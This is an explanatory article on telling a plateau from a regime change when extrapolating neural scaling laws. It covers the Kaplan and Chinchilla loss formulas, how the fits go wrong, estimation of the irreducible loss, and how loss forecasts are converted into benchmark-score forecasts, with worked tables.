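# Distinguishing a plateau from a regime change in scaling-law extrapolation

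## What do a plateau and a regime change look like?

A scaling law is an empirical rule that relates a machine-learning system's performance to the size of the model, the quantity of training data, or the amount of computation. In scaling-law extrapolation, researchers fit the rule to existing models and use it to predict the performance of larger ones that have not been built yet. Developers use these predictions to plan expensive training runs, and forecasters use them to estimate what later systems will be able to do.

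Extrapolation depends on the old relation continuing to hold, and sooner or later some result falls off the line. A plateau occurs when the curve flattens because the process behind it is nearing a limit, either of the method or of the test that measures it. A regime change occurs when the process changes, so that a curve from before the change no longer describes what comes after. It can bend the trend upward or downward. For a while, a plateau and a regime change can produce the same data points.

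### Loss, compute and the power law

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining loss measures the error of these predictions on text that the model did not see in training. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for logarithms to base 2. A loss of 3 nats means, roughly, that the model gave the right token a probability of one in twenty, while 2 nats corresponds to about one in seven.

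Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute, so long as the other two were not the bottleneck. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor:

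$$L(C) = A\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad \log L = \log A - \alpha \log C$$

As the right-hand version shows, a power law is a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes, where each equal step stands for multiplication by the same factor. For compute, α was about 0.050, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. With successive tenfold increases in compute, a loss of 3 nats falls to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by a little less.

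Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the upper end, though they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, writes the law with a floor, the irreducible loss, and only the part of the loss above that floor is straight on log-log axes. It also treats the law as a local description of the data, with slopes that can differ from one experiment to another. Because of the floor, raw loss bends gently towards the horizontal even when the law still holds. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that a fit without the floor can easily understate the exponent more than twofold.

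### What a benchmark score adds

Most people care less about loss in nats than about scores on downstream benchmarks, which are tests given to a model after training, such as exam questions and coding problems. The test itself sets a floor and a ceiling on the score. On a four-option multiple-choice exam, random guessing scores 25% on average, and the highest attainable score is 100%, or lower if the answer key contains mistakes.

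*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) starts from the simplest assumption, that a score rises roughly in line with capability unless the test is much too hard or much too easy, and smooths this relationship into an S-curve. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that scores tend to follow an S-curve against the logarithm of compute. A benchmark curve is therefore flat at both ends by construction, regardless of how the loss changes.

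The same fall in loss also doesn't always bring the same gain in skill. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that clear scaling laws exist only for loss on a fixed kind of text, as model size and the quantity of that text vary. When models are weak, getting better at predicting internet text also makes them better at mathematics and code. At larger scales this link weakens, because novel mathematics is very rare on the internet and a model can keep improving for a long time at predicting gossip, news and forum posts. The essay gives no measurements for this, and its author describes much of it as a practitioner's tacit knowledge, but the mechanism is plausible. It would allow a benchmark to flatten while the loss stayed exactly on trend.

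### What counts as a change of regime

The term "regime change" comes from economics, where recessions are the usual example. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) develops the view that different forces take over at some tipping point, as when falling demand and rising unemployment begin to reinforce each other. The alternative view is that a recession is a run of unusually bad luck in an economy that works the same way throughout. In Hamilton's simplest model, the economy is always in one of two states, each with its own average growth rate. US output grew by an average of 4.5% a year in the quarters that the official dating committee counts as expansion, and 95% of those quarters were followed by another quarter of expansion. Forecasts extrapolated from expansion data will therefore look accurate for years, then fail abruptly when a recession begins.

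Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, conclude that economic forecasts usually fail because the underlying relationships shift, especially the average level of a series. A somewhat wrong equation rarely causes failure on its own. For scaling laws, this suggests worrying less about the exact shape of the fit and more about whether the same process produced the models on the right of the graph as those on the left.

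### Three curves through five points

Early scores can be weak evidence of how larger models will perform. Suppose a developer trains a series of models, each with four times the compute of the one before, and the first five score 17, 23, 30, 37 and 43% on a test.

| Model | Observed score | Straight line | S-curve | Line with a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| 2 | 23 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 23.4 |
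| 3 | 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 37 | 36.6 | 36.8 | 36.6 |
| 5 | 43 | 43.2 | 42.9 | 43.2 |
| 6 | – | 49.8 | 47.9 | 56.4 |
| 7 | – | 56.4 | 51.8 | 69.6 |
| 8 | – | 63.0 | 54.5 | 82.8 |

The straight line gains 6.6 points per model. The S-curve has a ceiling of 60%. The broken line follows the straight one up to model 5 and then climbs twice as fast, which could happen if the developer found a better way to train. All three pass within half a point of every observed score, but by model 8 the highest and lowest are 28 points apart.

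Model 6 would not settle the matter either, because the straight line and the S-curve differ by only 1.9 points there. On a 400-question test, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A steepening of this size would probably show, but a slowdown is harder to classify. If the trend line breaks downward after model 5, to 3 points per model, it stays within three points of the S-curve through model 11. The gap reaches five points only at model 12, which needs about 16,000 times the compute of model 5. By then the broken line has passed 60%, which the S-curve never does.

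This is a generous example, because the data already lie on both sides of the S-curve's inflection, the point where its growth is fastest. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) found that S-curves fitted to time series tend to forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection to after it. *why sigmoids are so hard to predict* shows why algebraically. Far below its ceiling, a logistic curve (the standard S-curve) is almost exactly an exponential, so the early data contain very little information about where the ceiling is. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* adds that a curve that must eventually level off need not do so when somebody analyses it. The same ambiguity has arisen with real data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to measurements that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had fitted with an exponential. It concludes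 that choosing between such forecasts requires knowledge of the field, since the forecasts generally cannot be checked in advance.

### Why a curve flattens, and what should come next

For AI models, that knowledge is mostly about what causes a curve to flatten. There are at least four possible causes, and they imply different values for the next point.

Sometimes an apparent plateau is just the slowdown that the fitted law predicted. In November 2024, amid press reports that new models from leading companies were falling short, the economist Scott Sumner wrote about diminishing returns to training data in Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*. The pseudonymous writer gwern replied in the comments that "the returns have always diminished, right from the start", and that developers had used the power laws that quantify this decline to design their models. According to gwern, the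 reports mattered because they hinted at something worse than the law predicted. It would help if people used "diminishing returns" only for the predicted slowdown.

A result can be disappointing even when the scaling law holds, because the law itself predicts poor returns. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) estimates from the plots of Kaplan and colleagues that cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times the compute, which is easy to miss on logarithmic axes. If these poor returns fully explain a disappointing result, the next model should land on the curve, with a gain that could have been calculated beforehand.

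A plateau can also appear because a test is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the attainable maximum that the test no longer distinguishes better models. The next model will then score about the same as the last one on that test but visibly better on a harder one. Saturation is common enough that Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied it systematically in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*.

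A curve can also flatten because the method is near its limit. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports a clear small-scale example from speech recognition. A model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while a model with 87 million stayed close to the trend for longer. The two smaller models had run out of capacity, so more audio would not have helped them. In cases like this, the next point and those after it fall short of the old law until someone changes the method or, as in this example, enlarges the model.

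A bad training run can look just like such a limit, however. In the same experiments, some language models fell short of the power law as the data grew, and larger batch sizes and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* argues more generally that smooth scaling requires the objective, data, architecture, optimiser and infrastructure all to be sound. A single result worse than the power law predicts is therefore weak evidence that the method has reached its limit.

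The remaining possibility is that the developer had less compute or data by a given year than the forecast assumed. According to Forethought, GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. With the exponent of 0.050, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by about 19% and a tenfold increase by about 11%. Anyone who expected another 70-fold increase and got a tenfold one would see a slowdown, and gwern raised this as one explanation for the 2024 reports.

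Data can fall short in the same way. Kaplan and colleagues found that returns diminish if either model size or data stays fixed while the other grows, and that a model eight times as large needs roughly five times the data to avoid a penalty. When compute falls short, the next point depends on how much the developer spends, and a full-sized run should land back on the old curve of loss against compute. This shortfall can be called a regime change if the horizontal axis is the date, because that trend has broken, but not if the axis is compute.

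The 2024 reports were too vague to distinguish these cases. Gwern listed several possible explanations: training might have failed outright, the loss might have missed its predicted value, the models might have had too little compute, or the loss might have been on trend while benchmark scores did not improve. Only some of these would have been bad news for anyone hoping for continued rapid gains.

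### When a curve steepens

An upward turn in a curve can also have different causes. The test may have been so hard that earlier models scored near chance, in which case the acceleration comes from the test's difficulty and will fade as scores near the maximum. Developers may have spent more than the trend assumed. Or they may have changed the method, as they did with reasoning models, which are trained largely by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

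A steepening is difficult to predict even under laboratory conditions. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed a formula made of several power laws joined at smooth breaks, which looks like a bent line on log-log axes. It extrapolated more accurately than four older formulas on 75% of the language tasks they compared and 69% of the image-classification tasks. They also applied it to a small model that learned four-digit addition from training sets of different sizes, averaging more than a thousand runs at each size. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples, but the formula could extrapolate the curve accurately only when the fit included some runs with at least 720 examples.

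## How far can a fitted loss curve be trusted?

Most forecasts of loss use simpler formulas than the broken power law of Caballero and colleagues. These formulas apply a single law over the whole range, and most of the literature uses two versions of that law.

### Two formulas and how researchers fit them

Kaplan and colleagues combined their separate laws for model size and data into a single formula:

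$$L(N,D)=\left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}+\frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

N is the number of parameters, excluding token and position embeddings, and D is the number of training tokens. The exponents α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.095 set how fast the loss falls when only model size or only data limits it. The scale constants N_c and D_c depend on how the text is tokenized. With unlimited data, doubling N lowers the loss by about 5%. Under this formula, the loss approaches zero as N and D both grow without limit.

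Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added one. Researchers usually call their formula the Chinchilla law, after the model that came out of the work:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the extra loss from finite model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. A and B scale these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) traces this three-way split to classical results in learning theory.

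Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted a curve with five coefficients to the final losses. For each run, the fitting procedure takes the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed loss and applies a Huber penalty. This penalty grows with the square of small differences but only linearly for larger ones, so a few bad runs cannot dominate the fit. An optimiser adjusts the coefficients until the total penalty stops falling. It can get stuck in a poor solution, so researchers run it from many starting points and keep the best result. The usual grid, as described in *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026), has 4,500 starting points.

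### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Compute is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data. Minimising the Chinchilla formula under this constraint gives

$$N_{opt}\propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D_{opt}\propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If α and β are equal, model size and data should grow at the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best number of tokens per parameter then stays constant. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute. With a thousand times the compute, the model would be about 155 times as large and the data 6.5 times as large under their rule, whereas both would be about 32 times as large under the Chinchilla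 rule.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, credit other researchers with tracing the disagreement to three choices: how to count parameters, how long to warm up the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), and how to tune models of different sizes. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 10-million-parameter model needs 200 million tokens, so its ideal run would have ended well before the warm-up did. When the budget is small, a long warm-up penalises larger models most, because they get the fewest tokens. The best model size therefore looks too small at small budgets and seems to grow too quickly with compute.

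Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count has a similar effect. One of Kaplan and colleagues' small models, with two layers of width 128, has about 0.4 million parameters without its embeddings, which add another 6.6 million. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) offers a further explanation, that Kaplan and colleagues relied on the early stages of training runs and so favoured large models trained briefly.

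In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways, and their headline result was that the two should grow equally. But the coefficients they published for their loss formula imply exponents of about 0.45 for model size and 0.55 for data, which would double the tokens per parameter over a thousandfold increase in compute. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the data and refitted the formula. Their exponents were nearly equal, consistent with the headline result. But other people had already reused the original coefficients, including in a small open-source model, a popular blog post about running out of training data, and some of Epoch AI's own forecasts, according to Epoch's article on the replication, also titled *Chinchilla Scaling*.

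A better allocation of compute can shift later models onto a lower loss curve. The old fit then predicts too high a loss for them, even though the underlying method has hardly changed.

### How an unchanged law produces a plateau

With the best split at every budget, the Chinchilla formula reduces to a law in compute alone, L = E + A·C^(−α), where A and α now take new values. On log-log axes its slope is

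$$\frac{d\log L}{d\log C}=\frac{-\alpha A C^{-\alpha}}{L}=-\alpha\,\frac{L-E}{L}$$

When the loss L is far above its floor E, the slope is close to −α. As L approaches E, the slope shrinks towards zero, even though the coefficients stay the same.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives coefficients of the two-variable formula for C4, a large collection of web text. E is 1.87, A is 521, B is 1,488, and both exponents are 0.353. The exponent for compute is half that, 0.176.

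| Compute (operations) | Loss | Loss above the floor | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.49 | 1.62 | −0.082 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.59 | 0.72 | −0.049 |
| 10²² | 2.19 | 0.32 | −0.026 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.01 | 0.14 | −0.012 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.93 | 0.06 | −0.006 |

Throughout the table, every tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor, yet the local slope is 14 times as steep in the first row as in the last. Someone who extended the slope at 10²⁰ in a straight line would forecast a loss of 2.07 at 10²² and find 2.19. At 10²⁴ they would forecast 1.65, which is below the floor. They might well conclude that the loss had reached a plateau, but a log-log plot of L − E against compute would still be straight.

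Similar errors occur with real models. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to the five smallest models in EleutherAI's public Pythia suite and extrapolated from 1.4 billion to 12 billion parameters. The power law without a floor underestimated the largest model's loss by 0.50 nats. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, adding a floor cut the average error from 22% to 6% for one version of the suite and from 22% to 10% for the other.

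### What a wrong floor does to the forecast

The irreducible loss has to be estimated along with the other coefficients in the fit, so an error in one can offset an error in another. Suppose the C4 law above is exactly right, but a forecaster has data only from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. Two wrong values for the irreducible loss, each paired with its own exponent, can fit those data almost as well as the true law.

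| Compute (operations) | Floor 1.80 | Floor 1.87 (true) | Floor 1.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.487 | 3.487 | 3.487 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.952 | 2.947 | 2.942 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.587 | 2.587 | 2.587 |
| 10²² | 2.167 | 2.188 | 2.208 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.972 | 2.011 | 2.047 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.880 | 1.932 | 1.979 |

Over the range of the data, the wrong curves stay within about 0.006 nats of the true one. At 10²⁶ operations, they miss by about 0.05 nats. The curve is so flat there that small differences in loss correspond to enormous differences in compute. The fit with the low floor predicts a loss of 1.880 at 10²⁶ operations, but under the true law, reaching that loss takes about 20,000 times as much compute.

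Mlodozeniec and Frei found the same problem in four real ladders (series of models of increasing size). They extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute and compared all the fits they could find that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's fit. Depending on the ladder, these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. Part of the disagreement comes from poor optimisation, since the standard procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the true minimum. But better optimisation doesn't remove all of it. In a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore recommend reporting the whole range of near-best fits instead of a single curve.

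Lourie and colleagues repeated a fit on independent samples of 128 runs. The fitted curves agreed close to the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. They conclude that such estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to level off. This makes it hard to predict a plateau before it begins.

Ordinary error bars don't reliably show how far off an extrapolated loss may be. *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, finds in a simulation that standard confidence intervals contain the true loss less often than they should at compute scales beyond the data.

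### Choices that bend the curve before anyone fits it

Li and colleagues' survey, *(Mis)fitting Scaling Laws* (2025), found many published laws hard to reproduce. According to Lourie and colleagues, it found that laws based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer were particularly unreliable. Small details of procedure, such as the starting points and the optimiser's settings, also vary a good deal between papers, and Mlodozeniec and Frei's results show how much they can matter.

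Lourie and colleagues accept that small models cause problems but blame insufficient tuning of hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each scale, no law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings. The share of random combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

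This suggests another way to get a false plateau. If a developer tunes models of every size equally lightly, the small models will do worse than they could, while the large ones will be close to their best. The fitted curve will then be too steep, and a larger model will do worse than it predicts even if nothing is wrong with the model.

If every model in a ladder uses 20 tokens per parameter, parameter count N and token count D rise together, and the fit can't separate their effects on loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) argues for varying the ratio. A fixed ratio does little harm as long as later models keep to it, but developers often train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

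Some errors of method do relatively little harm. A common way to find the best model size for a compute budget is to fit a parabola to the losses at that budget and take its lowest point. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this gives biased answers even on noise-free data, because a parabola is symmetric and the true curve is lopsided when α and β differ. For Llama 3, Meta's model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, they estimate that the bias wasted 6.5% of the compute budget, or about $1.4 million. A small error in the fitted floor is more serious because it can spoil the whole long-range forecast.

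Changing the training text also changes the curve. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models on six datasets of web text, mathematics and code. The exponents on one dataset were between 0.88 and 1.13 times those on another, and the loss above the floor also differed in scale. A developer who switches to a new text mixture should expect a new curve, and comparing raw losses with the old curve may not be very informative.

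### Why a break beyond the data stays hidden

Perhaps a more flexible formula could see a regime change coming. The broken neural scaling law of Caballero and colleagues is the natural candidate:

$$\ln(y-a)=\ln b-c_0\ln x-\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i f_i\,\ln\Big[1+(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\Big]$$

x is the quantity that grows, such as compute or data, and y is the loss or error. The limit a represents the irreducible loss, b sets the overall scale, and c₀ is the slope of the first segment. Each break adds three parameters: d_i is its position, c_i is the change in slope, and f_i sets how gradual that change is. With no breaks, the formula is a power law with a floor at a.

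If there is one break and all the data lie far to its left, x/d₁ is close to zero, the bracket is close to 1, and y is almost the same whatever the value of c₁. For example, with c₁ = 0.1 and a fairly sharp break (f₁ = 0.2), the break changes the part of y above the floor by about two parts in ten million at x = d₁/10. With a very gradual break (f₁ = 1), the change is about 1%, which might be measurable, but a slightly different floor or slope could produce a similar change.

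The formula has a good record partly because many real curves bend, but in the four-digit addition experiment it needed data from well past the break. A formula like this can describe a regime change that has already begun, but a forecaster needs a reason from outside the curve to expect one earlier.

### Forecasts that have held

Some loss forecasts do hold far beyond the compute range used to fit them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues extrapolated well to models trained with 20 times the largest compute in their fits. The open-source Marin project extrapolated much further with its Delphi suite, released in 2026. According to a model card for the suite, Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team registered its forecast in advance and predicted the final loss of its largest model to within 0.2%. That model had 25 billion parameters and used 10²³ operations, about 300 times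 the compute behind the forecast.

A forecast registered in advance is much better evidence than a curve drawn afterwards. The team also kept the recipe steady, using explicit rules to set the model size and learning rate at each budget. But *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) notes that the suite has three models with different random seeds at each smaller budget but only one at 10²³, so luck may have helped with the headline figure.

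*Meta Models* (2026) reports an average error of 0.018 nats for the team's forecasts of all seven runs at 10²¹ operations and above. An ordinary Chinchilla fit to 81 smaller runs from the same suite had an average error of 0.149 nats, about eight times as large. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found a similar weakness in Hoffmann's original data. The Chinchilla formula described the full dataset well but predicted held-out runs less accurately as the compute gap between the fitted and held-out runs grew. Loss can therefore be quite predictable over two or three orders of magnitude, but the Chinchilla formula doesn't always predict it well.

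Delphi's largest run used only about 1/380 as much compute as Llama 3. Frontier developers may also change the data, architecture or optimiser between generations, so they may lack the consistent recipe that made Delphi a clean test.

### When the text runs out

All these laws assume that data can grow along with the model. If D stays fixed while the model grows, the loss in the Chinchilla formula approaches E + B/D^β, a higher floor than E. With the C4 coefficients and 100 billion tokens, that floor is 2.07 nats. A model of 5.1 billion parameters, which is well balanced for that much data, reaches 2.26. Spending a thousand times the compute on a larger model with no extra text lowers the loss only to 2.08, whereas spending it on both would lower it to 1.99. On a graph of loss against compute, the fixed-data curve looks like a method reaching its limit, but new text would restore progress.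 The formula may even underestimate the loss here, since it always predicts a lower loss for a larger model, while real networks that are too large for their data can overfit and get worse on unseen text.

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that two of their fitted laws eventually conflict. Their compute-optimal allocation increased data so slowly that the law for compute came to predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. The two crossed at about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats, though the compute and parameter estimates could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The researchers expected the laws to fail at or before that point. The crossing depended heavily on their allocation rule, which later work revised. Under the Chinchilla rule, data grow roughly as the square root of compute. The data-limited loss, calculated with Kaplan's own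 exponent, then falls almost as fast as the compute law predicts, so the crossing comes at a much larger scale.

Repeating text can postpone a shortage, since a few passes over the same text help nearly as much as fresh text, but further passes add less and less. A law fitted to fresh text will therefore predict too low a loss as repetition increases if it counts every repeated token as new. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) fits laws for blends that include a scarce dataset, using models of roughly 100 to 900 million parameters, and leaves open whether the exponents hold for models with several billion parameters.

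## How is a loss forecast turned into a benchmark forecast?

A developer who knows a future model's loss still doesn't know how many exam questions or coding problems it will get right. Predicting that requires a second relation, fitted to models whose loss and benchmark score are both known. A two-stage forecast predicts loss from compute, then score from loss. Some researchers leave out the loss and fit the score directly to compute. Others train no models themselves and rely on published results for released models.

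### The first forecasts

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 (2023) left out the loss. The benchmark was HumanEval, a set of programming problems on which a model's code passes if it runs correctly. According to Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models and extrapolated it over a thousandfold increase in compute:

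$$-\,\overline{\log p}\,(C)=A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here p is the share of attempts at a problem that pass, and the bar stands for an average over problems. Averaging the logarithms of pass rates can give a very different result from the usual headline score, which averages the pass rates themselves. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 1%, its average pass rate is 45.5%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 9.5%. The logarithm gives the hardest problems much more weight. It also captures an improvement from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred, which barely changes the ordinary score. The drawbacks are that each problem must be attempted many times and that the logarithm is undefined for a problem the model never solves. OpenAI also noted that results on individual problems could get worse with scale while the aggregate improved smoothly.

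Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, went through the loss. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web datasets, and found that the error rate averaged over 17 benchmarks followed an exponential curve in the loss on web text:

$$\mathrm{Err}(L)=\varepsilon-k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

At a very high loss, the error rate is close to ε. As the loss falls, each further drop of 0.1 nats removes more error than the last, because the slope kγe^(−γL) keeps growing. In this formula, the score levels off only because the loss approaches its irreducible value E, at which the error rate reaches its minimum of ε − k·e^(−γE). An error in the fitted value of E therefore causes an error in the benchmark's predicted maximum score.

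Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss from compute and the ratio of tokens to parameters, then put that loss into the error formula. They tested this method on models with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, which took about 20 times the compute of all the runs behind the forecast. For the model trained on the RedPajama dataset, the predicted average error rate was off by 0.05% of its true value. This accuracy was probably partly luck, since the forecast was off by 2.9% on another dataset and by 3.6% for a smaller RedPajama model trained on 900 billion tokens.

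The forecasts for single benchmarks were much worse. For the same RedPajama model, the relative error was 5% on ARC-Easy (school science questions), 14% on LAMBADA and 26% on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene). With the other two datasets, the HellaSwag error was about 80%. Averages are easier to predict partly because errors in opposite directions cancel, but averaging also hides changes in individual skills. If one benchmark out of 17 stalls 17 points below its forecast, the average falls only one point below its forecast.

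Selecting tasks also helped. Gadre and colleagues kept only benchmarks on which at least one model of 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance, though they found that including harder ones did not invalidate the result. Other researchers later reanalysed the tasks one by one. Gadre and colleagues fitted the error formula to only six models, and when they left out the largest, with 1.4 billion parameters, the prediction error for the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They could predict loss from runs with 1/300 of the target's compute, so the benchmark stage needed runs with much more compute than the loss stage did.

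### Measuring the loss on the answers

Loss on general web text may poorly predict a model's score on a science exam. For Llama 3, Meta instead used the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is the usual loss computed only on the text of that answer. Meta predicted this loss from training compute, then converted the prediction to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* that this forecast covered only one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, and that Meta first had to find the best model size for each compute budget.

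Bhagia and colleagues wanted a method that needed less compute and would work for several benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Their targets were two larger models with the same data mix, one with 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion tokens, the other with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the targets' combined compute. The smaller target used roughly 80 times as much compute as the largest ladder run, and the larger target roughly 200 times as much.

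In the first stage, they fitted the Chinchilla formula to the loss on correct answers, which they call the task loss. In the second, they fitted an S-curve from that loss to accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(L)=\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}+b$$

L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, b is the score of a very weak model, and a is the height of the rise. k is negative because accuracy falls as loss increases. The second fit used about 1,400 training checkpoints, plus an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy. That point kept the curve sensible on tests where the small models scored too low to show its upper end.

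Across eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The average error was below 2 points on four of them, including HellaSwag and MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. On ARC-Challenge, the error was about 17% of the true score for both targets. A developer can get some warning of such failures from the ladder before training the target. When a benchmark's task loss fluctuated more over the last ten snapshots of a 1.3-billion-parameter run, the second stage tended to be less accurate on that benchmark (correlation 0.82).

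Bhagia and colleagues scored the tests by comparing the likelihood of each answer's full text. Their successful forecasts are for this format, which small models can already handle. The alternative format lists the options and asks the model for a letter. Models can't use that format reliably until they have several billion parameters, so the small ladder models provide little evidence about it.

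### Does it matter which loss the forecast uses?

The different losses are closely related. Suppose the losses L₀ and L₁ on two kinds of text each follow a power law in compute, with floors E₀ and E₁ and exponents α₀ and α₁. Eliminating compute from the two equations gives a relation between the losses themselves:

$$L_1=E_1+K\,(L_0-E_0)^{\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_0}$$

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' loss-to-loss prediction uses relations of this kind. The exponents in their experiments differed little between datasets, so the curve relating the two losses is nearly straight. A developer can use such a relation to convert a loss forecast for one text mixture into a forecast for another, or a forecast for web text into one for exam answers.

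Krajewski and colleagues found that several candidate losses could each explain more than 95% of the variation in benchmark accuracy, and concluded that the choice matters little. But they were testing fit within the data, and the choice mattered a great deal when Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated. When they replaced task loss with loss on C4 web text, the relative error fell from 16.9% to 1.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge, but rose from 0.7% to 5.0% for the 13-billion-parameter model on MMLU. A forecaster has to choose a loss before the target model is evaluated, and so before these errors are known.

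### How a small loss error becomes a large score error

Even with the right loss and the right curve, the second stage can magnify an error from the first. Take a benchmark whose accuracy runs from 0 to 100% and depends on loss as follows:

$$p=\sigma\big(k(L_0-L)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad \frac{dp}{dL}=-k\,p(1-p)$$

With k = 10 per nat, the slope at the midpoint is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 per nat, so an error of 0.03 nats in the forecast loss shifts the predicted score by about 7.5 points. The next table gives the exact results when the forecast loss is 0.03 nats too high.

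| True loss, relative to midpoint | True score (%) | Forecast score (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| +0.2 | 11.9 | 9.1 | −2.8 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 42.6 | −7.4 |
| −0.2 | 88.1 | 84.6 | −3.5 |
| −0.4 | 98.2 | 97.6 | −0.6 |

On a four-option exam, where guessing already earns 25%, the errors would be three-quarters as large.

At the midpoint of this imaginary benchmark, the Marin team's average loss error of 0.018 nats would translate to an error of 4.5 points, and the Chinchilla fit's error of 0.149 nats would translate to about 32 points.

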